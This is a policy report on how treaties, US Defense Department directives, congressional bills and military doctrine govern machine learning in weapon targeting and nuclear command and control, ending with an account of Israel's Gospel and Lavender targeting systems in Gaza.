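# Rules on machine learning in weapon targeting and nuclear command

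## How targets are chosen, how nuclear orders are given, and where machine learning enters

Machine learning is software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Armed forces use it to spot objects in satellite and drone imagery, rank possible targets and steer weapons, and the United States is exploring its use in analysing the radar and satellite data that would warn of a missile attack. The rules on these uses are spread across treaties, national statutes, defence ministry orders, military handbooks, supplier contracts and political promises. Most of them concern what a person must do before a weapon is used. Judging these rules requires some knowledge of what people already do when an air force goes from an image of a building to bombing it, and when a nuclear order passes from a leader to a launch crew.

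### From detection to strike

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides the process behind a planned air strike into six phases, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff teach a cycle with nearly the same headings. First the commander states what the campaign should achieve. NATO's governing council approves the broad sets of targets, such as air defences or fuel supplies, from which every later choice must come.

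In the next step, target development, analysts break down the enemy's forces into their components, identify the important ones, and open a file on each candidate target with its identity, location, function and significance. A board of operations, intelligence and legal staff checks the file against the commander's aims, the rules of engagement and international law, and assesses how credible the sources are. Candidates that pass go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are limits on when or how to hit them. Places that law or policy protects go on a no-strike list.

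In the third phase, specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians. In the fourth, the commander approves a prioritised list, which amounts to a formal order to engage. In the fifth, the air, land and sea commands plan and carry out the missions. In the sixth, analysts assess the damage, track civilian casualties and recommend either striking the target again or removing it from the list.

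Positive identification applies throughout the sequence and means reasonable certainty that the thing at a given location is a valid military objective. NATO divides it into function and location. An image classifier can be very good at labelling a shape as a truck and fixing its coordinates but provide no information about whether the truck carries soldiers or a family.

The other check is collateral-damage estimation. NATO has no method of its own and uses the American one, in which certified analysts consider what stands near the target, the type of weapon, the method of attack and the time of day, and then assign a level. Van Hoofstat (2017), in *Targeting*, gives the example of an enemy headquarters at level 5, the level at which analysts have to estimate casualties. The target sheet gives estimates of 250 casualties by day and 12 by night, and lists the headquarters as cleared for night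 attack only. NATO already has a rule on how far a commander may rely on a computed number, since it describes such an estimate as "intended to aid and not replace the judgement of the commander".

Legal advisers should take part from the beginning, but they only advise, and the commander is responsible for the decision. Staff must keep formal records of the reasoning and the advice, especially when they validate a target and when the commander approves it.

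Many targets can't go through this full process because they appear, or are finally located, during the current period of operations, usually 24 hours. Crews and staff handle these through "dynamic targeting", a compressed sequence of steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. They detect something, determine where it is, keep it in view, choose a weapon and get clearance, strike, gather what intelligence they can, and judge the result. For the most urgent targets, the commander may have to accept more risk. The procedure does not cover close combat or self-defence.

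Machine learning can enter at nearly every step. During target development, it can flag vehicles in imagery, link intercepted signals to places and rank possible targets. When planners match weapons to targets, it can suggest pairings or estimate how many people are in a building. Inside the weapon, it can recognise the target in the last seconds of flight. After the strike, it can compare images taken before and after. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), places most current deployment upstream of the use of force, in planning, targeting and evaluating the effects of attacks.

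The commander still approves the target in all these cases. But software may have processed the target's file several times by then, and an early mistake stays in the file. If a model labels a school as a barracks during target development, the lawyer and the commander review a file that describes a barracks. They will catch the error only if someone checks the underlying evidence, which is the work the software was meant to save.

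### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, procedures and people that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry orders to nuclear forces. American NC3 is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a projected cost of $154 billion to sustain and modernise them from 2025 through 2034.

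The sequence begins with early warning. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars detect the missiles in flight. The assessment that follows relies on dual phenomenology, the military's term for using two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. Two are used because a fault that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other.

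If the system shows an attack or an anomaly, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other commanders. They describe what seems to be coming and set out the options. The president alone then decides, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. As chairman, General Mark Milley said he was part of the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

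The president then proves his identity to officers at the Pentagon, the US defence department, with codes that he reportedly carries on a card. He also sends them his choice from the prepared war plans in the briefcase that an aide keeps near him. Strategic Command, the headquarters for US nuclear forces, turns the order into instructions for bombers, submarines and missile silos. If ground links fail, aircraft can relay the order to the submarines. The crews then prepare and launch the weapons.

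A missile from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in half that. In the worst case, where the president wants to fire before the incoming warheads land, some analysts estimate that he would have under ten minutes to decide, after allowing for the mechanical steps. He can also choose to wait, because bombers can take off early and submarines would probably survive. Defenders of prompt launch argue that he would wait if the warning were ambiguous. Critics point to the false warnings of the Cold War and doubt that the option of prompt launch is worth having. Other nuclear-armed states publish less about their procedures, which may not match the American ones.

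The launch decision is a single step in this chain. Everything before it informs the president and everything after it carries out what he chose, and the proposals for machine learning cluster in the part before. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes several:

- Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, was developing software in 2024 for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks.
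- A model could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles.
- Software could look for odd patterns in sensor readings and so expose a faulty instrument before anyone takes its output for an attack.
- The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in September 2026 for technology that joins satellite, radar and other intelligence and finds connections that analysts miss.

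Each of these could make a false alarm less likely. Agahi also gives the main reason for caution, which is that detecting a launch is a different task from judging whether it is a threat. That judgement depends on political and military context that a sensor model may lack. Dual phenomenology is valuable because radar and infrared sensors fail in different ways. But software that merges both streams before a human sees either could introduce a failure common to both, and the officers on the conference call might have no quick way to notice.

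A rule that reserves the launch decision for a human therefore does not cover most of the chain. The president could give the order personally while relying on information that software had assembled, with only a few minutes to question it.

### How much the human does

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further action by an operator once it is activated. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), its sensors measure heat, shape, speed or sound, and it applies force when the readings fit a generalised "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where. A missile that locks on to a tank its operator has chosen is not an autonomous weapon under this definition, however advanced its guidance.

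A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action, leaving the decision to a human. One example is a program that marks a building as a probable weapons store, which an officer then checks before deciding whether to order a strike. The missile-track software above is another example.

The line between the two depends little on how advanced the technology is. An anti-vehicle mine contains no machine learning but is a rudimentary autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, while a large model that processes a whole theatre's intelligence may never fire anything.

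People also describe these arrangements by where the human stands relative to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after someone takes a positive step, such as the officer approving the strike on the weapons store. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it, as when a ship's close-in gun fires at incoming missiles and an operator can cancel. With the human out of the loop, either nobody is watching or whoever is watching cannot step in. The mine is again a clear example, as is a loitering munition that circles over an area, with no link to its operator, until a radar switches on below.

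Most autonomous weapons in service today have a human "on the loop", meaning an operator who supervises the weapon and can intervene. According to the ICRC, operators supervise almost all of these weapons in real time, and armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. The ICRC sees these limits loosening, with more offensive systems, more kinds of target and more interest in swarms.

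None of these labels measures the quality of the human's contribution. An operator on the loop can stop an attack only if it is slow enough to allow intervention. An officer in the loop may approve many recommendations without really examining any of them. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias, and the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* lists such over-reliance among the main risks of decision-support systems. This is why many states and campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", under which a human understands the attack and can decide and intervene in time. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a looser standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and does not require a human to approve each strike.

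### What the law of war already demands

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to machine learning as it does to artillery. Its central targeting rule, distinction, allows attackers to direct force only at combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Attackers may not target soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, to give warning where circumstances permit, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

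These duties fall on people. Someone firing an ordinary weapon can assess one target at one moment. The user of an autonomous weapon can't assess each target at the time of the strike, so in the ICRC's reading the user has to make the legal assessment before activation, and it has to cover every strike the weapon might make, over its whole area and for as long as it stays active. How hard that is depends on the target. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, but one that looks for the utility trucks enemy soldiers have taken over may well hit the same model of truck full of fleeing civilians. The assessment is harder still when the targets are people, because a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person in seconds, and a man putting down his rifle may produce much the same sensor data as a man about to raise it.

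In judging proportionality, several states, including the United States and Britain, weigh the military advantage of an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for concerted strikes, such as those by loitering munitions hunting the radars of one air-defence system, but not for a series of unrelated strikes by a weapon left running. With decision-support systems, the danger is that commanders may mistake an estimate of civilian harm for the answer to the legal question of whether an attack is proportionate. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, argues that the duties to take constant care for civilians and precautions in attack come first, and that commanders must exhaust them before and during any proportionality assessment.

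Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for the crimes of subordinates under his effective control if he knew or had reason to know of them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine concerns human subordinates, since a weapon cannot commit a crime. After an unlawful autonomous strike, a prosecutor therefore has to establish what the person who activated the weapon knew and intended, and what the officers above that person knew, which is hard when the system is poorly understood.

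Weapons review is the earliest check. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty with the most detailed rules on attacks, requires each party to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A reviewer can do this only if the weapon's behaviour is predictable. The ICRC concludes that a weapon whose learning software can change how it works during an attack, in ways its user cannot foresee, would probably be indiscriminate by nature and so unlawful in all circumstances. It also holds that a software change affecting how a weapon selects or engages targets requires a new review, which is a heavy demand on any system that is updated regularly. The ICRC concedes that states differ on what existing law requires. It is even less clear whether a target-ranking program counts as a "means or method of warfare", and a state that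 thinks it does not may skip the review.

Several of the states that matter most here never joined the Protocol. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but did not ratify it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states are therefore not parties. Britain and France joined, but stated their understanding that its new rules do not cover nuclear weapons. Distinction, proportionality and precautions still bind states outside the Protocol as customary law, the unwritten rules that form when states consistently act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. Article 36 is not clearly customary law, though the United States reviews its weapons under internal rules.

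States also differ on how an attacker must treat doubt. Under the Protocol, an attacker in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian. When NATO adopted its targeting doctrine in 2021, the United States recorded its view that customary law contains no such presumption and that one might demand more certainty than combat allows. The Pentagon moved closer to its allies in July 2023, when it revised its law-of-war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. For software that outputs a probability, the rule on doubt affects where to set the threshold for identifying a target.

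### What gives a rule its force

The instruments that regulate all this differ a great deal in whom they bind and in how easily someone can undo them.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States that have joined | The parties together; one party can usually withdraw after notice |
| Statute | The government and people of one state | The legislature |
| Internal directive | The department's own personnel | The head of the department |
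| Supplier contract | The buyer and the seller | Both, by agreement |
| Doctrine | Commanders follow it by default and may depart from it with reason | The military body that issues it |
| Political declaration | Nobody in law; a government that breaks it pays in reputation | Any endorsing government, for itself |

A UN General Assembly resolution is a recommendation. As with a declaration, states can ignore it without breaking the law, even if they voted for it.

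NATO offers its targeting handbook as guidance, though the handbook is so detailed that it is easy to mistake for law. Policy may set commanders stricter limits than humanitarian law does, but never looser ones. Member states can enter reservations to passages they dislike. The United States entered ten, on matters from the definition of a target to the role of gender advisers, and directed its personnel to follow American doctrine where the two conflict.

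A statute can state a policy without imposing a legal duty. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 is a statement of policy that the use of artificial intelligence "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. If the Pentagon bought software that weakened a nuclear safeguard, it would be going against this policy. By contrast, section 499 of Title 10 of the US Code requires the Pentagon to assess every year how well NC3 would withstand a cyberattack, so skipping the assessment would break the law.

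## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and its 2026 rewrite

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal order that the Pentagon first issued on 21 November 2012. It sets design, testing and training standards for weapons that use autonomy to find or attack targets, but bans no particular weapon. For the most autonomous of these weapons, three senior officials must agree before development starts and again before troops get the weapon. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, due by 3 September. No new text seems to have been published by early December, so the January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is still the latest public one.

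### The failures it guards against

The original directive aimed to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that lead to "unintended engagements", as the Federation of American Scientists noted within days of its release. The current text defines these as uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including civilian harm beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

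The Patriot, a US Army air-defence missile system, failed in this way twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the jet had not answered the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, believed their display and fired. A British inquiry in 2004 found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad and that the soldiers' training had not prepared them to spot false alarms. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained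 its operators to trust the software.

A rule that a person must approve each shot would not have saved the Tornado's crew, because soldiers approved the shot that killed them. The directive's definition of "failure" includes human error, poor interaction between people and machines, coding mistakes, jamming and decoys, as well as faulty hardware. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level "while meeting mission objectives", which need not be the lowest possible level.

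### What changed in 2023

The directive's ten-year term ran out at the end of 2022, and according to Lawfare, the update was mainly meant to make the policy clearer. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who had led the working group that drafted the original, called it the first major update since 2012. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Both descriptions are fair, because the revision changed much of the document but little of the policy.

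The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, a flow chart for deciding which weapons need senior approval, and a working group to help officials through the process. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) a few weeks later thought these additions had turned a vague review into a procedure people could follow. Under the shorter version, no weapon was publicly known by 2019 to have gone through the senior review, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

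The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon referred to a "human operator", while the 2023 definition refers only to an "operator". The change has no practical effect because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it selects and engages targets by itself after activation, even with a human on the loop. Weapons with such a human are called "operator-supervised" and must be designed to let that person end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones and decide when to fire, as long as the operator chooses the targets.

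Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on what counts as a "specific target group". The term covers a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a particular model. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous when sent after five tanks that a drone has just seen crossing a bridge, and autonomous when sent to find any tank of that model in the valley. Homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view.

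A weapon's category therefore depends partly on what crews intend and how they behave, which outsiders can't determine by inspecting the hardware. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and that the definitions need updating but not replacing. Keeping them has a practical advantage because the whole approval process depends on them. Their weak point is the boundary between categories, since as seekers get better at searching, a service can describe an increasingly wide search as the pursuit of a group that an operator selected.

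The directive also excludes mines, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles, cyber tools and systems that are not weapons. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them. The exclusion of systems that are not weapons matters most for machine learning. A stand-alone program that ranks targets for an officer is not a weapon system, so most decision-support software falls outside the directive, however much the officer relies on it.

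### The two rounds of approval

The directive sets standards for every weapon it covers, including those that don't need senior approval. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and lawyers must review it. If it cannot complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch it off.

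The senior review comes on top of this, once before "formal development" and once before "fielding". For the largest programmes formal development begins at Milestone B, a set decision point in the Pentagon's purchasing system, and for others it begins after the preliminary design review. Research and early prototypes can therefore go ahead without approval. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use by whatever purchasing route, including as a prototype. Tests and exercises don't count. This is how the Department of Defense divides the work between the rounds:

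| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow it |
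| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests cover realistic conditions and show that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon |
| Safety and security | The design minimises failures and their consequences | Protections are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

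Before development begins, the officials also check that the design limits the time and area of engagements and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets.

Weapons in four groups skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets;
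- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again selecting only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

A weapon that selects people as targets by itself therefore always needs senior approval, though the directive does not forbid it. The exemption for base defence is more surprising, because it would seem to cover a Patriot battery protecting a base from missiles, and a Patriot shot down a Tornado in 2003. Such weapons have little time to act and armed forces have used them for decades, which is a reasonable argument for exempting them. But the exemption leaves the ordinary rules on testing, training and controls as the directive's only protection against another such shootdown.

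In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The general standards and the duty of legal review still apply. The directive does not define urgency or set a time limit on a waiver.

### A loitering munition goes through the review

Suppose the Army wants a small loitering munition that destroys mobile air-defence launchers. The munition flies to a square area ten kilometres on each side, circles for up to 40 minutes and runs its camera feed through an image model. If the model finds a close enough match to a launcher, the munition dives at it.

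The Army first has to classify the munition. If an operator watches the video and picks out the launcher, the munition is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the operator sends it after one particular battery that a satellite located ten minutes earlier, the Army could probably still call it semi-autonomous. But the Army wants it to attack any launcher of a certain model inside the box. A model is a type of target, not a specific group, so the munition is autonomous. A button that lets the operator call off the dive would make it operator-supervised, but the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence, and this one attacks. Adding a mode in which the operator picks each target wouldn't avoid the review, because one autonomous mode is enough to trigger it.

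If the Army is unsure whether a weapon needs review, it can ask the working group for advice. Because the group gives this advice on request, the service that wants the weapon makes the first judgement.

Before development, the three officials examine the design, the test plan and the preliminary legal review. They check what the munition does at minute 41, when it has to break off or get fresh input from its operator. If the enemy is jamming the link, it can only break off. They also check what else in the box might resemble a launcher, such as a crane truck or a fuel tanker. The test plan should include decoys and camouflage.

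Two years later the officials review the munition again, now with test results. Say that in desert trials one dive in fifty went towards a civilian truck. The directive sets no acceptable error rate. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and it leaves the officials to weigh the results against the consequences of a mistake. They might approve the munition for open desert only, and commanders would then have to keep to that limit.

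Next year the Army retrains the image model to recognise command vehicles as well, and wants to fly the munition over towns. Both the target set and the surroundings have changed substantially, so the munition must go through both rounds of review again. It is less clear whether a software update that only improves recognition of the original launcher needs new senior approval. The Army must test the update, but it needs new approval only if the change is substantial enough to fall outside the earlier one. For software that engineers update every few weeks, much will depend on how loosely the Army interprets "substantially". If a war breaks out in the meantime, the vice chairman can ask for a waiver.

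At no stage does the process require anyone to look at the launcher before the munition dives on it.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central standard is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association pointed out that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version explains what is appropriate. The surrounding text gives some guidance by requiring officials who review a design to confirm that it allows for judgment in the "planning and employment processes" a military service intends to use. An officer can thus exercise judgment by choosing the area, time limit and type of target before the weapon finds a target.

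American officials like the phrase because it is flexible. In a paper for the Geneva talks in 2018, the US government argued that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. A ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile can't wait for a person to approve each burst, and slowing it down would put the crew at greater risk without protecting any civilians. When the target is a building in a city and there are hours to decide, people can be far more involved.

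Human Rights Watch accepts that the 2023 text shows a serious effort to have processes in place, but says it does not adequately address the ethical, legal and accountability problems of these weapons. Critics object to the standard of "appropriate" judgement because the institution that wants the weapon also decides how much judgement is enough. The reviews are internal and the directive does not require officials to publish their decisions, so outsiders cannot learn from past cases what "appropriate" has meant in practice. That seems to be a bigger weakness than the vagueness itself, since courts and regulators routinely clarify vague legal standards through public decisions.

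Britain and NATO use similarly vague language. The Cove, an Australian Army professional site, lists the Pentagon's phrase alongside Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Public statements can also go further than the directive. A Pentagon official said in June 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If so, the department could drop this practice without breaching the directive.

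### The order to rewrite it

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version, and a later secretary can amend or withdraw it without a vote in Congress. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change to the directive, but it does not give them a veto.

An internal rule also depends on the staff who apply it, and recent evidence on that is discouraging. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects told the auditors that their requirements were not aligned with the department's six tenets for responsible AI, and officials on three did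 not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches staff about the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are looser than the directive, some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample. But the directive relies on the same responsible-AI policy and on monitoring in the field, so the gaps matter for weapons too.

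By spring 2026 the department itself wanted a new version of the directive. At a Senate hearing on 19 May, Senator Joni Ernst said that the budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields uncrewed systems, was rising from $225 million to $55 billion, a pace the directive was not designed for. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran. His examples were autonomous mine-hunting in the Strait of Hormuz and an interceptor in space that might have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. He said the policy should account for the different risks of different systems and change more often.

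The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the secretary 90 days to update the directive and requires the department to review it every year afterwards. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's wider policy, which calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The policy defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. It also includes terms for suppliers that grew out of the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

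The public part of the memorandum emphasizes that commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible and accountable for decisions, but it does not use the phrase "human judgment." The memorandum also has a classified annex. An update to the directive could keep the human-judgment standard alongside accountability or replace it with accountability. Replacing it would be a real change, because an officer can be accountable for an attack by a weapon that gave him little chance to exercise judgment.

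In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz were fairly relaxed about the order. Horowitz, now outside government, saw more continuity than change in the memorandum. He wrote that an update was already expected and made sense given the pace of the technology, and that a version the public could understand would be useful. But he questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible use. Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, wanted Congress to put the revised weapon rules into law once they came out.

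The deadline passed on 3 September. No text of an update is public, and there is no clear report that the Pentagon issued one, so outsiders can't tell whether the definitions, exemptions or senior review have changed. The department may be late, or may have finished the update and kept it internal. In April the Joint Staff approved a revised targeting doctrine without announcing it, and journalists uncovered it only in June.

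Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth has been speeding up the legal and safety reviews that accompany the directive. On 28 September he signed a memo on weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo requires lawyers to finish their reviews within ten days of getting the information they need, and it bars the services from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. Many of these weapons defend bases under an operator's supervision and are already exempt from the senior review, so the legal and safety reviews are most of the checks they still face.

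### Bills that would put limits into law

A statute would prevent the secretary from changing at least some of these rules. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June, would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee, which was working on the annual defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, a more likely way for such requirements to become law.

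The committee approved its version of that bill within days. The text largely follows language from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). It bases its framework on human judgement and ultimate human responsibility, but accepts lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep lethal force under human authority, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

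NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a bill that would make some of the directive's testing rules law. The Pentagon would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety testing. The bill does not say what human judgement would involve. If Congress copies the phrase without defining it, the Pentagon will keep the power to interpret it, much as it has since 2012. The reporting duties may matter more, because they would give people outside the department regular information about what goes wrong.

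The House passed its own bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that it contains a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, with Democrats objecting to military action involving Iran and to the bill's overall cost. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged legislators to include strong limits. By early December, there was no sign that any of these provisions had become law.

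### The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for a four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service would also set up a component command. Owen West, who reports directly to Hegseth, took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit to lead the planning effort, Project Agincourt.

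On 30 November, West and his deputy set a timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command in a memo obtained by Vincent (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). They planned to consult Congress on new powers by 31 December, send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

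Sources disagree on how much the Pentagon needs Congress to set up a new unified combatant command. Vincent writes that the command requires statutory authorisation. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) says existing law lets the president create the command himself and notify Congress within 60 days, though the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and extra budget and purchasing powers might need legislation. The Senate committee's defence bill would authorise a separate command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. By December, however, support for including it in the final bill looked weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

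The new command's "service-like authorities" matter most for oversight. Under the directive, the services design and test a weapon and submit it for review, while combatant commanders use it within the limits of its approval. The new command would do some of both. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that Hegseth wants to fuse purchasing with operations and move "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units. Engineers would learn faster from combat, which is the lesson he draws from Ukraine. But the organisation vouching for a weapon's safety would also be eager to use it.

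Special Operations Command already has such an arrangement on a smaller scale. It buys some of its own equipment as well as fighting, and the directive gives its commander the same duties as the service secretaries, including submitting autonomous weapons for senior review. The 2023 text assigns no such duties to the new command, which did not exist when it was written. But its definition of fielding covers prototypes in operational use, so the new command could not avoid the review simply by calling a weapon experimental. The mission statement that Vincent quotes covers speed, scale and cost, but not who would check the weapons.

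## Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza

The Pentagon's directive mostly leaves out decision-support software. The most closely reported wartime use of such software is Israel's in Gaza after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The Israeli military acknowledges two systems. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other objects that may have a military use. Lavender deals with people suspected of belonging to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, armed groups in Gaza. How officers used the output is disputed. Most of the public evidence comes from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, and the military says their account is false.

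### What the officers described

Gospel came first. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that in the May 2021 operation "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these are rates of producing targets, not of striking them. For the next war, Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites the army's figure of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. Nobody has published how many of those targets Gospel first suggested.

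The Lavender system became public in April 2024, when *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reported interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system used surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. By their account, its developers trained it on known members of the two groups to detect the same traits in other people, and it scored almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, lists traits that could raise a score in a similar system, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone or address. The book does not name Lavender, and Lavender's exact inputs are not public. A new phone or address is weak evidence that someone is a militant in a war that has driven people from their homes.

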